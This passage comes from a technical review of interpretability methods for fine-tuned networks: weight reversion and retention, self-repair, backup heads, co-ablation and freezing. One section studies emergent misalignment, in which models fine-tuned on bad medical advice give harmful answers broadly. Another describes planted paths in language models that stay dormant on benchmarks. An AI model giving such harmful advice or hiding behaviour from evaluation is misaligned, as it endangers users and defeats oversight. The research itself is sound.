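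Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that sensible explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and they attribute the reported cases to how the directions were trained and evaluated. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, support part of this objection. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the example above, the diagonal contributes +2 and the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, contributes −2, for a total of zero.

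Search methods that reward a larger effect tend to select such parts. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments on 14 models, one common method found directions that often had a far greater effect at the end of the network than the whole activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of switching the whole input. Much of what looks like a powerful hidden path may therefore come from the search method.

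Still, it seems hard to deny that the paths are exploitable. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted paths in pretrained language models that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, then used the same kind of search to look for a direction that controls gendered answers. When the most visible kind of planted path was present, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through the planted paths. Liu knew the right answer because the paths were artificial, so these figures do not measure how common natural ones are.

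By analogy, the risk in a weight-retention test should depend on how the experimenter chose the updates. Liao and colleagues retained whole types of weight, such as all the attention value and output weights, without searching for a combination that worked. Panigrahi and colleagues instead optimized the selection for task performance, which favors any updates that produce the right answer, regardless of mechanism. Their retained models did not outperform the fully fine-tuned ones on average, so there is no obvious excess of the kind that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe. However, matching the full model's accuracy does not prove that a retained model uses the same mechanism.

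Dormant paths can also affect the result of a reversion. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs a small network in which an intervention has no visible effect in one range of contexts but flips the answer in another. Similarly, a reversion that appears harmless on the test questions may flip the answers to other questions.

### Whether rankings survive

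Finding which updates matter most may not require exact effect sizes, and Rushing and Nanda give a good reason to think ablations can still find them. Compensation is usually partial, and a few components matter far more than the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same argument with the Chinchilla figure. If later layers restore 70% of an important component's contribution, the remaining 30% is still large compared with most other components' effects. Mueller likewise expects single ablations to find the main component in cases of preemption and miss only its backup.

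The argument holds if the differences in importance are larger than the differences in compensation. Let two components contribute $a_1$ and $a_2$, and let the network restore shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of them. The larger contribution still shows the larger loss when

$$\frac{a_1}{a_2} > \frac{1 - r_2}{1 - r_1}$$

If the network restores 70% of the first contribution and none of the second, the first must be more than 3.3 times as large as the second to still rank above it. If the network restores 90%, the first must be more than ten times as large. If it restores everything, the first will rank below the second no matter how large it is. Gupta and colleagues found full restoration in their smaller Pythia models, so this does happen, at least on narrow tasks.

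For weight updates there is a further point in the argument's favour. When A and B together make up the whole update, the difference between their costs is

$$\text{cost}(A) - \text{cost}(B) = f(A) - f(B) = \text{gain}(A) - \text{gain}(B)$$

Reversion and retention therefore always rank two such groups the same way, however strong the interaction, but they can rank three groups differently. Take the substitutes from the first table and add a third group, C, that always raises the score by 8 points. Reverting A still lowers the score by 5 points, reverting B lowers it by 10 and reverting C lowers it by 8, so reversion ranks C above A. Retention gives 60 points for A, 65 for B and 8 for C, so it ranks C last.

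C could overtake A without being important, as long as it had no substitute. Rushing and Nanda concede that this kind of error is likely for borderline components, where a study has to decide what to include. With a cutoff of 0.5 logits, a component that contributes 1.2 logits and whose removal is 70% repaired would show a loss of only 0.36 and be excluded, while one that contributes 0.6 with no repair would be included.

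The argument also depends on importance being concentrated in a few places, but fine-tuning updates often seem to be spread out. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) found that randomly discarding 90% or even 99% of the individual changes from supervised fine-tuning, then scaling up the rest, keeps performance roughly the same. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) reports that this fails when the changes are large or too many are discarded. Where random discarding works, no particular small set of changes can be indispensable. However, this doesn't show that the discarded changes did nothing, because the scaling makes each surviving change stand in for many others.

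Liao and colleagues' random selections, which they did not scale up, support the same conclusion. Keeping a random sixth of the weight updates in each fine-tuned layer recovered between 26% and 61% of the improvement in loss, depending on the task. If the effects were additive, a sixth of the updates would recover about 17%. Adding the other five-sixths recovers the remaining 39% to 74%, an average of 8% to 15% per sixth. An update therefore improves the loss much more when the model has few other updates than when it has nearly all of them, and a reversion test always measures it in the second situation.

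The training method may affect how concentrated a skill is in the weights. Panigrahi and colleagues found that about 0.01% of the weights could account for most of a skill after training with plain stochastic gradient descent. Models trained with AdamW, which most language-model developers use, had no such small set unless training also penalized the total change in the weights. So rankings may be most reliable under conditions that are not the usual ones.

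In the extreme case, all the groups of weights may contribute equally, leaving no ranking to recover. If a skill adds 6 logits and 60 groups contribute 0.1 each, reverting any one group lowers the score by at most 0.1 before compensation, and perhaps by 0.03 after it. None of the 60 individual reversions would reach a cutoff of 0.5, although reverting all the groups together would remove the skill.

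Mueller argues that the components missed in keeping the search manageable are not missed at random. Networks may store some kinds of function more redundantly than others, and a method that overlooks redundant causes will consistently miss the more redundant ones. For fine-tuning, this would mean that reversion tests tend to find the updates that nothing else can replace, whether or not those updates contribute most to the change in behavior.

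## Experiments that revert and retain fine-tuning updates

To distinguish an update that does little from one that other updates can replace, experiments need to both revert and retain updates, ideally the same ones in the same model. Liao and colleagues ran both tests on five image classifiers. Comparable experiments on language models are less complete, and some give the opposite result, in which the model needs certain components that restore little by themselves.

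### Five image classifiers

All five classifiers started from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to place images and matching texts close together in a shared space. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with one text per class, such as the name of a flower, and picks the closest. Four classifiers used a large 24-layer version. One learned to recognize 13 patterns in synthetic financial charts, another 102 kinds of flower, a third 10 types of land use in satellite photographs, and the fourth 100 aircraft models. The fifth classifier repeated the flower task with a smaller 12-layer version. Fine-tuning changed only the last six layers of the image network and left the class texts unchanged.

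Liao and colleagues then reverted or retained one group of updates at a time, without further training. The table shows the results for the attention value and output weights and for the MLPs. "Recovered" is the share of the accuracy improvement that remained when the researchers kept only that group's updates.

| Task | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning | Value-output: points lost when reverted | Value-output: recovered alone | MLP: points lost when reverted | MLP: recovered alone |
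|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6% → 98.5% | 0.0 | 80.8% | 1.4 | 98.9% |
| Flowers | 78.7% → 99.0% | 1.5 | 54.7% | 5.0 | 86.2% |
| Satellite photographs | 47.0% → 97.7% | 1.0 | 86.9% | 2.4 | 96.0% |
| Aircraft | 31.1% → 74.3% | 6.1 | 42.8% | 12.7 | 68.2% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7% → 97.4% | 3.0 | 43.8% | 12.4 | 80.8% |

The chart classifier is the clearest case. Reverting the value-output updates left its accuracy at 98.5%, yet adding only those updates to the pretrained model raised accuracy from 13.6% to 82.2%. The margin of error on the reversion result is about ±0.8 points, and two more training runs gave changes of 0.3 points or less.

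Liao and colleagues originally predicted that the value-output updates would matter little in either test and would recover at most 25% of the improvement, while the MLP updates would recover at least half. But the value-output updates recovered more than 25% in all five classifiers. If the team had run only the reversion test on the charts, the result would have seemed to confirm the prediction.

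The separate effects do not come close to adding up to the full improvement. On the charts, reverting the query-key, value-output and MLP updates one group at a time removes 2.6 points in total, or 3% of the improvement, while retaining them one group at a time recovers shares that total 213% of it.

This happens because either half of the update is nearly enough on its own. When the MLPs are reverted, the model keeps its attention updates and still classifies 97.1% of the charts correctly. It also keeps the changes to its normalization layers, but these recover nothing by themselves. The model that keeps only the MLP updates classifies 97.6% correctly.

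On the aircraft task, reverting the value-output updates does lower accuracy by 6.1 points, but retaining them alone raises it by 18.5, about three times as much. In all five classifiers, each of the three groups of updates adds more by itself than its reversion removes, though by varying amounts. This difference is the interaction defined in the previous section, and it is negative every time. The aircraft classifier is therefore a milder case of the same pattern. It may need more of its updates because its task is harder, since even with all of them it gets a quarter of the images wrong.

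Reverting the MLP updates removed 45% of the improvement in the smaller flower model, compared with 24% in the larger one. Gupta and colleagues' Pythia results would suggest the reverse, since their larger models compensated less. But the flower comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the six fine-tuned layers make up half of the small network and only a quarter of the large one. The zero loss on the charts also varies between models. In another small version of CLIP that learned the charts equally well, reverting the value-output updates lowered performance by 2.9 points.

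The value-output reversion and retention tests both leave one set of biases at its fine-tuned values, so they are not exact complements. This matters little, since reverting all biases lowers the retained chart model's accuracy only from 82.2% to 81.9%.

### How much of the contrast comes from the metric

A classifier that is almost always right can lose much of its certainty before it starts making mistakes. When Liao and colleagues reverted the value-output updates in the chart model, accuracy stayed the same, but the average margin between the right class and its closest rival fell from 7.576 to 6.057. The average margin also fell in the other four classifiers, by between 0.98 and 2.94. So these updates were contributing in every fine-tuned model, including the chart model.

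An accuracy ceiling does not fully explain the contrast between reversion and retention, because some of the contrast remains in the margins. Retaining only the value-output updates recovered 28.3% of the chart model's margin improvement. The pretrained model misclassified 86% of the charts, so its average margin was almost certainly negative and the full improvement must have exceeded 7.576. The value-output updates alone therefore added more than 2.1 to the margin, while reverting them removed only 1.5. Part of this gap may come from how the margin is measured, because the closest rival class can differ from one edited model to another.

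Liao and colleagues also measured cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model gives the right class a low probability. On the charts, reverting the value-output updates changed the loss by −0.008, an improvement indistinguishable from zero. Retaining only those updates recovered 74.6% of the loss improvement. The satellite results were similar: reverting the updates changed the loss by 0.004, and retaining only them recovered 82.2% of the improvement.

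The loss also has a floor, so this result should not be read as independent confirmation. If a chart has only one serious rival class, a margin of 7.6 gives a loss of about 0.0005 and a margin of 6.1 gives about 0.002. Reversion can therefore cut the margin considerably on charts the model already gets right while hardly changing the average loss. Slightly lower confidence on the few charts it gets wrong would be enough to offset this small increase. On the aircraft, where the model is less certain, the same reversion raised the loss by 0.20.

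### Whether it matters which weights are kept

The value-output weights would not be special if any sizeable part of the update recovered as much. Liao and colleagues therefore compared them with ten random selections that contained the same number of weights from each layer, a sixth of the total. The query-key weights are another useful comparison because there are equally many of them. The table shows how much of the loss improvement each selection recovered.

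| Task | Value-output | Random, average of ten | Query-key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 74.5% | 55.5% | 46.6% |
| Flowers | 62.9% | 34.4% | 24.1% |
| Satellite photographs | 82.0% | 60.9% | 46.4% |
| Aircraft | 50.4% | 28.0% | 23.3% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 48.4% | 26.0% | 11.3% |

The value-output updates beat every random selection in every classifier. The random selections hardly differed, ranging from 55.4% to 55.6% on the charts. The advantage also appears in accuracy where there is no ceiling effect. With only the value-output updates, the aircraft model classified 49.3% of images correctly, compared with at most 40.4% for a random selection.

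The type of weight evidently matters. The value-output selection keeps whole matrices that training adjusted together, while a random selection breaks up every matrix it draws from, but this difference alone doesn't explain the value-output selection's higher recovery. The query-key selection also keeps whole matrices, and it recovered less than the random ones in all five classifiers. The MLPs' higher recovery is less remarkable because they contain four times as many weights as the value-output group.

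The selections match in the number of weights but not in the total size of the changes. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* shows how misleading size can be. The experimenters trained a small image network to memorize random labels for 50,000 pictures, then reset all but one type of weight and measured how quickly the network could memorize a new set of random labels. Keeping only the convolutional weights, which make up the first six layers, preserved much of the head start from the first task, and so did keeping only the fully connected weights of the last layer.

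The fully connected and convolutional weights worked for different reasons, even though they look like substitutes. During the first training run, the fully connected weights had grown to 23.7 times their starting size and the convolutional weights to only 1.14 times. When the experimenters scaled the fully connected weights back to their starting size but kept their pattern, the head start disappeared. Scaling back the convolutional weights made almost no difference. The fully connected weights had helped only because they were large, since larger weights lead to larger training steps when the learning rate is fixed.

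The experiment measured relearning, not compensation, but it shows that two groups of weights can each preserve a benefit without carrying the same information. Differences in the size of the changes are probably a smaller problem in the chart classifier, where fine-tuning changed the MLP and value-output weights by nearly the same proportion. Still, a selection matched for both the number of weights and the size of their changes would be a stricter control.

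### Whether the updates correct the same mistakes

Two groups of updates could each recover most of an improvement by correcting different images. To check for this, Liao and colleagues took the images that each pretrained model had misclassified and counted how many were classified correctly both when only the value-output updates were retained and when only the MLP updates were retained.

On the charts, both models corrected the same 532 of the 674 errors, or 79%. Each model corrected so many errors by itself that the overlap would be about 77% even if the two sets of corrections were unrelated. On the aircraft, both models corrected only 25% of the errors, but unrelated corrections would have overlapped on about 14%. The association beyond chance is therefore stronger on the aircraft, even though the overlap is much smaller.

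Some of that association probably arises because some images are easier than others. The two models also share everything that the pretrained network contributes. They gave the same wrong answer on 448 of the 1,379 aircraft errors, more than the 345 that both corrected, and many of those 448 answers may be the pretrained model's old mistakes.

The experiments show that different updates can recover overlapping behaviour, but they do not trace which components compensate after a reversion. Liao and colleagues recorded predictions, losses and margins after editing weights. They did not record whether the updated MLPs contributed more once the value-output updates were reverted, a measurement that would distinguish compensation from overlap.

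### Updates with a readable meaning

The reversion result is more surprising because the value-output updates are visibly related to the task. Liao and colleagues took the two strongest directions in each head's update and looked for phrases close to them in CLIP's shared space. In the chart model, 41 of 96 heads had a direction that matched financial vocabulary. No head did when the team repeated the training with the same images but generic texts instead of financial ones.

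This readable content did not predict how much accuracy fell after reversion. The large flower model had 74 such heads and the aircraft model had 61, but reverting the value-output updates reduced accuracy a quarter as much in the flower model as in the aircraft model.

Deleting the matching directions gives a rough idea of how much damage the other updates can mask. In the fully fine-tuned chart model, deleting 56 of them lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. In the model that retained only the value-output updates, the corresponding deletion lowered accuracy by about 31 points more than deleting random directions did. For the satellite photographs, the losses were 13.6 points and about 37. For flowers, they were nearly the same, at 1.3 and about 1.6 points, so the other updates do not always mask the damage.

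The two deletions differ slightly. In the retained models, the team recalculated the remaining directions after each deletion, and it had no random comparison in the full satellite model. Both edits remove pretrained function along with the update.

All of this evidence comes from five classifiers trained with nearly the same recipe, and most of the results come from one training run per classifier. The error margins cover variation across test images, not across training runs. The team also designed the loss, margin and random-selection comparisons after seeing the accuracy results. The contrast on the charts is too large for this to matter much, but the smaller differences between tasks are less certain.

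### Components that are needed but not sufficient

There is also evidence of the reverse pattern in language models. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained Llama models of about 3, 8 and 13 billion weights with versions trained to follow instructions. They tested the models on six formatting instructions, such as writing the whole answer in capital letters, and checked automatically whether each answer complied.

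They ranked heads and individual MLP neurons in two ways. Activation patching copies a component's activation from the instruction-trained model into the pretrained one while both process the same prompt. Weight patching copies the component's weights instead, which amounts to a retention test of a single component.

Sun and colleagues averaged the difference between the instruction-trained model's internal state with and without an instruction to get a direction that represents the instruction. They scored each copy by how far it moves the pretrained model's state in that direction, as a share of the full gap between the pretrained and instruction-trained models. They used only instructions for which this direction was reliable.

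The two rankings had little in common. Activation patching favoured attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching favoured neurons in early layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the early neurons produce a signal for the instruction, the middle heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into text. This would explain the mismatch, because a head that relays a signal has an important activation even if fine-tuning hardly changed its weights.

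They tested the idea by ablating highly ranked components in the instruction-trained model and by restoring their fine-tuned weights in the pretrained model. Ablating a few of the heads identified by activation patching sharply reduced compliance, but restoring the same heads recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons identified by weight patching reduced compliance more, and restoring them recovered more of it. In one example, restoring only the top components from weight patching made the 3-billion-parameter pretrained model write in capitals. The pattern was similar for another instruction at all three model sizes. The team presents these comparisons mostly as charts, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their exact size.

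Sun and colleagues do not fully specify what their ablation did, and the meaning of the results depends on it. They write that restoration and ablation use "the same replacement operator", which copies chosen weights from one model to the other. If ablation applies this operator in the opposite direction, it would revert the heads to their pretrained weights. But they also call the procedure a knockout, which often means setting a component to zero.

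If the ablation reverted the middle heads to their pretrained weights, their updates are required jointly with other updates. The instruction-trained model needs the middle heads' updates, but those updates have no signal to route in the pretrained model. If the ablation instead set the heads' outputs to zero, it also removed their pretrained function, so a large loss would not show that the updates matter.

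Restoring heads might also recover little because the procedure leaves out some of their weights. In the newer Llama models, several heads share the same key and value weights, so Sun and colleagues copied only a head's query and output weights. If fine-tuning stored something important in the value weights, the restored head lacked it. This omission could matter, because in the image classifiers the value-output pair recovered far more than the query-key pair.

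The neurons' strong restoration result is also partly due to how the team chose them. Weight patching ranks components by what their weights can restore, so the top-ranked ones should do well in a restoration test. Their success is not guaranteed, because the ranking uses the internal direction and the final test uses the written answer, but this selection method still gives weight patching an advantage over activation patching in the comparison.

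Sun and colleagues also traced which early neurons supply the middle heads. For each of the 20 top-ranked heads, they listed the 200 neurons whose updates supported it most, and on average about 35% of these also ranked near the top in weight patching. The smallest model has over 229,000 neurons, so chance overlap would be close to zero. But both rankings come from multiplying the same weight changes by gradients of closely related scores, so they would tend to overlap even if the proposed route were wrong.

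### Neurons that fail only as a group

Removing a fairly small set of early neurons could make the instruction-trained model suddenly stop following the instruction, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Sun and colleagues describe this effect as threshold-like. Removing late neurons caused a more gradual decline.

Compensation is one possible explanation. If several neurons can produce the same signal, the remaining ones might make up for the loss of one or two but not for the loss of all. A saturated later component could have the same effect without responding actively, as long as the signal stays strong enough to saturate it.

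The scoring rule could also create a threshold, because an answer meant to be in capitals fails if even one word is in lower case. If each word in a 200-word answer has a 0.1% chance of being in lower case, about 82% of answers pass. At 1%, about 13% pass, and at 2%, about 2% pass. A steady rise in small errors would therefore look like a sudden collapse, even if the neurons did not interact in their effect on each word. The rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since late neurons showed a gentler decline, but scoring each word would help to separate the rule's effect from interactions between neurons.

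Another limitation of the search method is that it retains only one component's update at a time, so it would miss neurons whose updates work only together. Testing every neuron individually would have taken about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest, so Sun and colleagues estimated most neurons' effects from gradients in the pretrained model. In the smallest model, the estimates found about 80% of the top 1,000 neurons from the exact tests, but in the larger two they found only about half.

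### Models fine-tuned into misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They have tried to remove it by deleting directions from the residual stream, which is more like the deletions in the image classifiers than like reverting the fine-tuning updates.

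Some of the simplest test models use LoRA adapters of rank one. Each adapter adds a single fixed direction to the residual stream, and only the amount varies from token to token. Researchers computed a "misalignment direction" for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by subtracting its average activation on acceptable answers from its average on harmful ones. Deleting this direction in a version with nine adapters reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. Deleting the same direction in a model with 336 adapters, which had been trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, reduced the rate from 20.2% to 4.5%.

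In a version with only one adapter, the effect of deleting the misalignment direction depended on where it was deleted. Deleting it from the adapter's output reduced misaligned answers by 30%. Deleting it from the entire residual stream at the same layer reduced them by 76%, and deleting it at every layer reduced them by 98%.

Fine-tuning added only the adapter to this model, so removing the adapter would remove all the misbehaviour that fine-tuning caused. The 30% figure therefore shows that most of the adapter's influence acts along other directions, and it is a poor measure of the adapter's importance. The direction the adapter writes in is almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.04 (0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical).

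The gap between 76% and 98% suggests that later layers write the misalignment direction again after it is deleted at one layer. This might be self-repair, where later layers write more of the direction because it is missing. But later layers may also convert the rest of the adapter's output into the same direction even without the deletion. This second explanation has some support, because adding the two nearly perpendicular directions separately causes changes in later layers that are much more alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.42. Telling the explanations apart would require comparing what the later layers write with and without the deletion.

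A 2026 experiment on a seven-billion-weight Qwen model, also trained on bad medical advice, adapted a method for finding "function vectors", activations that make a model perform a particular task. A search through 1,008 heads and blocks of neurons selected 17 heads. Copying their activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36, close to the original model's 30.

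The components that fine-tuning changed most were not the ones that affected behaviour most. The rank correlation between the size of a component's weight change and its effect on behaviour was −0.167 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). This is weak evidence that larger changes matter less, particularly because the search tested only the 200 components with the largest weight changes, and the correlation among all 1,008 could differ considerably.

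The result could also occur without compensation. As with the middle heads in the Llama models, copying a head's activation can correct an answer even if fine-tuning never changed that head's weights.

The same Qwen experiment removed a single direction and tested the model on 15 medical questions. Safe answers rose from 1 to 6, and clearly unsafe ones fell from 12 to 5. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a difference in safe answers at least this large about 8% of the time. The experiment used one training run of the model, and another language model judged the answers. The improvement is plausible, especially since removing the direction raised safe answers from 3 to 10 on a set of 36 questions. However, its size is very uncertain.

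Adding the direction to the original model greatly changed its multiple-choice scores, but most of that effect did not carry over to its written answers. On multiple-choice questions, the margin in favour of the safe answer fell from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size reduced it only to 19.9. Judged by this margin alone, the direction would seem to have installed the bad behaviour. In written answers, however, the number of safe responses fell from 14 to 9 out of 15 with the real direction and to 12 with the random one. Only two answers were clearly unsafe with the real direction, and one with the random direction.

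After the direction was removed, nine of the 15 answers were still unsafe or borderline. Self-repair could explain this, but the behaviour may also depend on several directions, or the estimate of the relevant direction may be imprecise. The experiment did not measure how later layers responded, so it gives no reason to prefer self-repair to these simpler explanations.

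## Tests that reveal hidden compensation

To distinguish compensation from simpler explanations, an experimenter has to intervene a second time while the first edit is still in place. The experimenter can remove the component suspected of compensating and see whether the score drops sharply, or hold that component at its pre-edit output so that it cannot respond to the edit. Most of the evidence for these tests comes from ablating attention heads, and that they also work for fine-tuning updates is largely an inference.

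### Removing components together

Measurements on the intact model can miss a backup entirely. In Gong and colleagues' constructed example, the backup has no influence while the main component works, so ablating it has no effect and the gradient of the score with respect to its activity is zero. The same is true of an equally active neuron with no connection to the output. Any method that considers only a component's own activity, gradient and ablation effect must therefore rate the two equally. Telling them apart requires removing the main component.

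The simplest test for a suspected backup is to ablate it together with the component it may back up and compare the damage with the sum of their separate effects. In the name task, ablating the three name movers and eight backups together lowered the margin by 1.30 logits, 1.9 times the 0.67 logits obtained by adding the eleven single-head effects. For a random set of the same size, the joint damage was close to the sum.

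Conditional co-ablation turns this comparison into a search. The experimenter supplies a primary set $S$, here the name movers, and ablates every other component $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ removed. If $z$ stands for the logits and the subscript lists what has been ablated, the two effects are

$$\delta_u = z_{\varnothing} - z_{u}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_{S} - z_{S\cup u}$$

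and the score is the growth in their size:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(\delta_{u|S}) - E(\delta_u)$$

$E$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so it contributes nothing to $E$. $E$ is also zero for a component that matters equally in both conditions, however important it is.

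The change in a component's effect has an exact meaning in terms of interactions. Let $I_T$ be the part of the joint effect of ablating a set $T$ that no smaller subset of $T$ accounts for. For a pair, this is the joint effect minus the two separate ones. Then

$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R\cup u}$$

With three name movers, the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one term for all four heads. Conditional co-ablation gives their total from two ablations per candidate, but not the individual terms, and terms with opposite signs can cancel.

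Scoring the 141 candidate heads took 283 evaluations of the prompt set, plus the unedited run. The method needs no gradients, and 16 prompts worked almost as well as 96. The whole scan took six minutes on one GPU for a Llama model with eight billion weights and 1,024 heads.

The ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, a ROC-AUC of 0.941 (0.5 is chance). The best standard attribution method on the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring each head's effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting its effect before, reached 0.758. This was lower than 0.941 because it also gives high scores to heads that already mattered before the removal.

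Gong and colleagues checked whether any large disturbance would have exposed the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. Using these as the primary set gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, below chance.

The 0.941 is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because only eight heads are labeled as backups and the labels come from an experiment that also removed the name movers. Ranking heads by the measurement used in that experiment gives 0.971, though only four of the eight known backups rank in the top eight. The intact model also contains more information than 0.665 suggests, because heads can be compared with each other instead of scored in isolation. Real backups are evidently not completely dormant, since heads are likely to be backups if their activity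 rises and falls with that of the name movers (0.93) or if they attend to the right name (0.96).

The experimenter also has to supply the primary set. A single name mover was enough to reach 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the figure to 0.74. Starting with a few components one is confident about therefore seems safer than including every plausible one.

The method did less well elsewhere. Across twelve tests involving four kinds of head, the rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried out was positive in eleven, but averaged only 0.123, with averages of 0.20 for name movers and 0.03 for heads that detect repeated tokens. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues ablated the main induction heads together with ten heads that the method had picked. Averaged across model families, this did 6.7 times as much damage as ablating the main heads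 with ten random ones. The gradient method that had scored 0.665 on the name task did slightly better, at 6.9 times, without removing anything first. Conditional co-ablation is useful for finding heads that may compensate, but its score is a poor measure of how much each one compensates.

### Freezing later components

Freezing tests whether a suspect's response actually sustains the score. The experimenter records the suspect's output in an unedited run, makes the edit, and replays the recorded output so that the suspect cannot react. The repair attributed to a component $u$ is then

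$$\text{repair}(u) = m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S,\ \text{freeze } u)$$

where $m$ is the margin. This takes one recording run and one further run for each set of components to be frozen.

Freezing the eight known backup heads after removing the name movers caused a drop of 0.57 logits. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, but with a standard deviation of 0.37 across prompt samples, so 0.57 is not far outside what random heads can produce. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by conditional co-ablation caused a drop of 0.90.

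Freezing heads that are not backups can also produce a loss, so a larger loss does not mean a better list of backups. A gradient method chose eight heads that included none of the known backups, and freezing them produced a loss of 1.36. Freezing heads selected by the change in their direct contribution produced a loss of 1.62, but that selection repeatedly included L10H7, the copy-suppression head. Freezing L10H7 keeps it suppressing "Mary" at full strength even though the prediction it normally restrains has weakened. The resulting loss reflects the drop in suppression that freezing prevents, not a takeover of the name movers' job.

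Freezing can also distinguish compensation from overlap. In the earlier example with updates A and B, if B's component compensates, its output rises from 0 to 3 after A's reversion, so holding it at its output from before the reversion would lower the margin from +1 to −2. If the updates merely overlap, the component's output is 3 throughout, and freezing it would leave the margin at +1.

The main danger of freezing components is that it blocks ordinary relaying as well as repair. In the earlier example, an attention layer adds 2 logits and a later MLP adds 1 more because of it, so ablating the attention layer lowers the score by 3. If we freeze the MLP, it keeps adding the 1 logit it computed before the ablation, so the score falls by only 2 and the formula gives a repair of −1. If another component restores 1 logit at the same time, freezing both gives a total of zero, which hides both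 the relay and the repair. It is safer to freeze components one at a time before freezing them in groups.

Normalization factors can be frozen in the same way. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head and froze every later head and MLP, once with normalization free to change and once with it fixed. The difference between the two runs is due to normalization alone. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalization divisors throughout GPT-2 Small, the ROC-AUC for finding the backup heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backup heads kept most of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to a negative value. Rescaling had evidently been adding noise to the comparison. Before ablating anything, Gong and colleagues checked that replaying the recorded factors in an intact run reproduced its logits to within 0.001, an easy way to catch procedural mistakes.

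Fixing the divisors removes part of the model's normal response. This helps find a cause, but the result without fixed divisors is the one that describes how the edited model behaves.

### Completeness and patching in both directions

A set of components can reproduce a model's behaviour and still leave out the model's backups. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced a completeness test for circuits, which removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should behave alike whichever components are removed.

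Gong and colleagues tested only the removal of the name movers, since nobody can test every possible removal. Without the backups, the circuit's change in margin differed from the full model's by 0.47 logits. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced the difference to 0.24, whereas adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the name movers' removal reduced it further, to 0.18, but on average only one of those heads was a known backup. A circuit can therefore agree closely with the full model on a single removal even when the wrong heads have been added to it.

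*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses a simpler test, removing the whole circuit from the model and checking whether the model then fails at the task. If the circuit omits a backup path, the model may still succeed. Automated searches often miss backup paths because most of them corrupt one connection at a time in an otherwise normal run. If two connections can substitute for each other, a search that scores each one separately discards both, and a search that deletes connections as it goes keeps only the one it tests last.

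Restoring connections in a corrupted run misses those that work only together, so the paper searches by both corruption and restoration. It treats connections as jointly required if only corruption finds them, as substitutes if only restoration does, and as additive if both do. In GPT-2 Small, removing the circuits found by the combined search damaged performance on all three tested tasks more than removing equally large circuits found by corruption alone. The two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so the usual test of a circuit would not have revealed the difference.

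The classification depends on where each search stops. If one list of connections is longer than the other, some additive connections appear on only the longer list and get the wrong label. The paper makes the lists equally long, which reduces the problem, but this choice isn't based on how many connections of each type the model contains.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of corrupting a component equals the effect of restoring it plus an interaction with the rest of the model. Reversion cost and retention gain are related in the same way. The two effects can differ greatly for a single head. Restoring one name mover, L9H9, in a corrupted run raised the margin by 2.58 logits, the most of any head, but corrupting it in a normal run lowered the margin by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth.

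Conversely, all nine heads that detect the repeated name ranked among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads under corruption, but only one did under restoration. The corrupted prompts contained three different names, so a restored detection head had nothing to pass its signal on to. Both rankings are correct, but either one alone would leave out part of the mechanism.

These interactions shrink when the two inputs are more alike. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in a component's output between the two inputs and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. The interaction is then

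$$I = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ measures the average curvature of the later computation. The interaction disappears if either change is zero or if the later layers respond linearly. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.51 with the three-name prompts but 0.92 when the experimenters merely swapped the names. One would expect the same of weight updates, so that small updates interact little unless the later layers respond very nonlinearly, though the experiments cover only activations.

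A head's interaction with the rest of the model does not identify its partner. The four known backups that behave most like name movers all had negative interactions, as expected of substitutes, but removing the name movers changed the effects of three of them by at most 0.02 logits. L10H2 had a small overall interaction, but its contribution rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. This is another reason to treat the list of eight backups as a rough standard.

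The sign of the interaction is easy to misread because it depends on which of Vaidyanathan and colleagues' formulas is used. Substitutes have a negative interaction in the formula for one component and its surroundings. In the formula for several components, the interaction is the extra damage from removing them together, so substitutes have a positive one.

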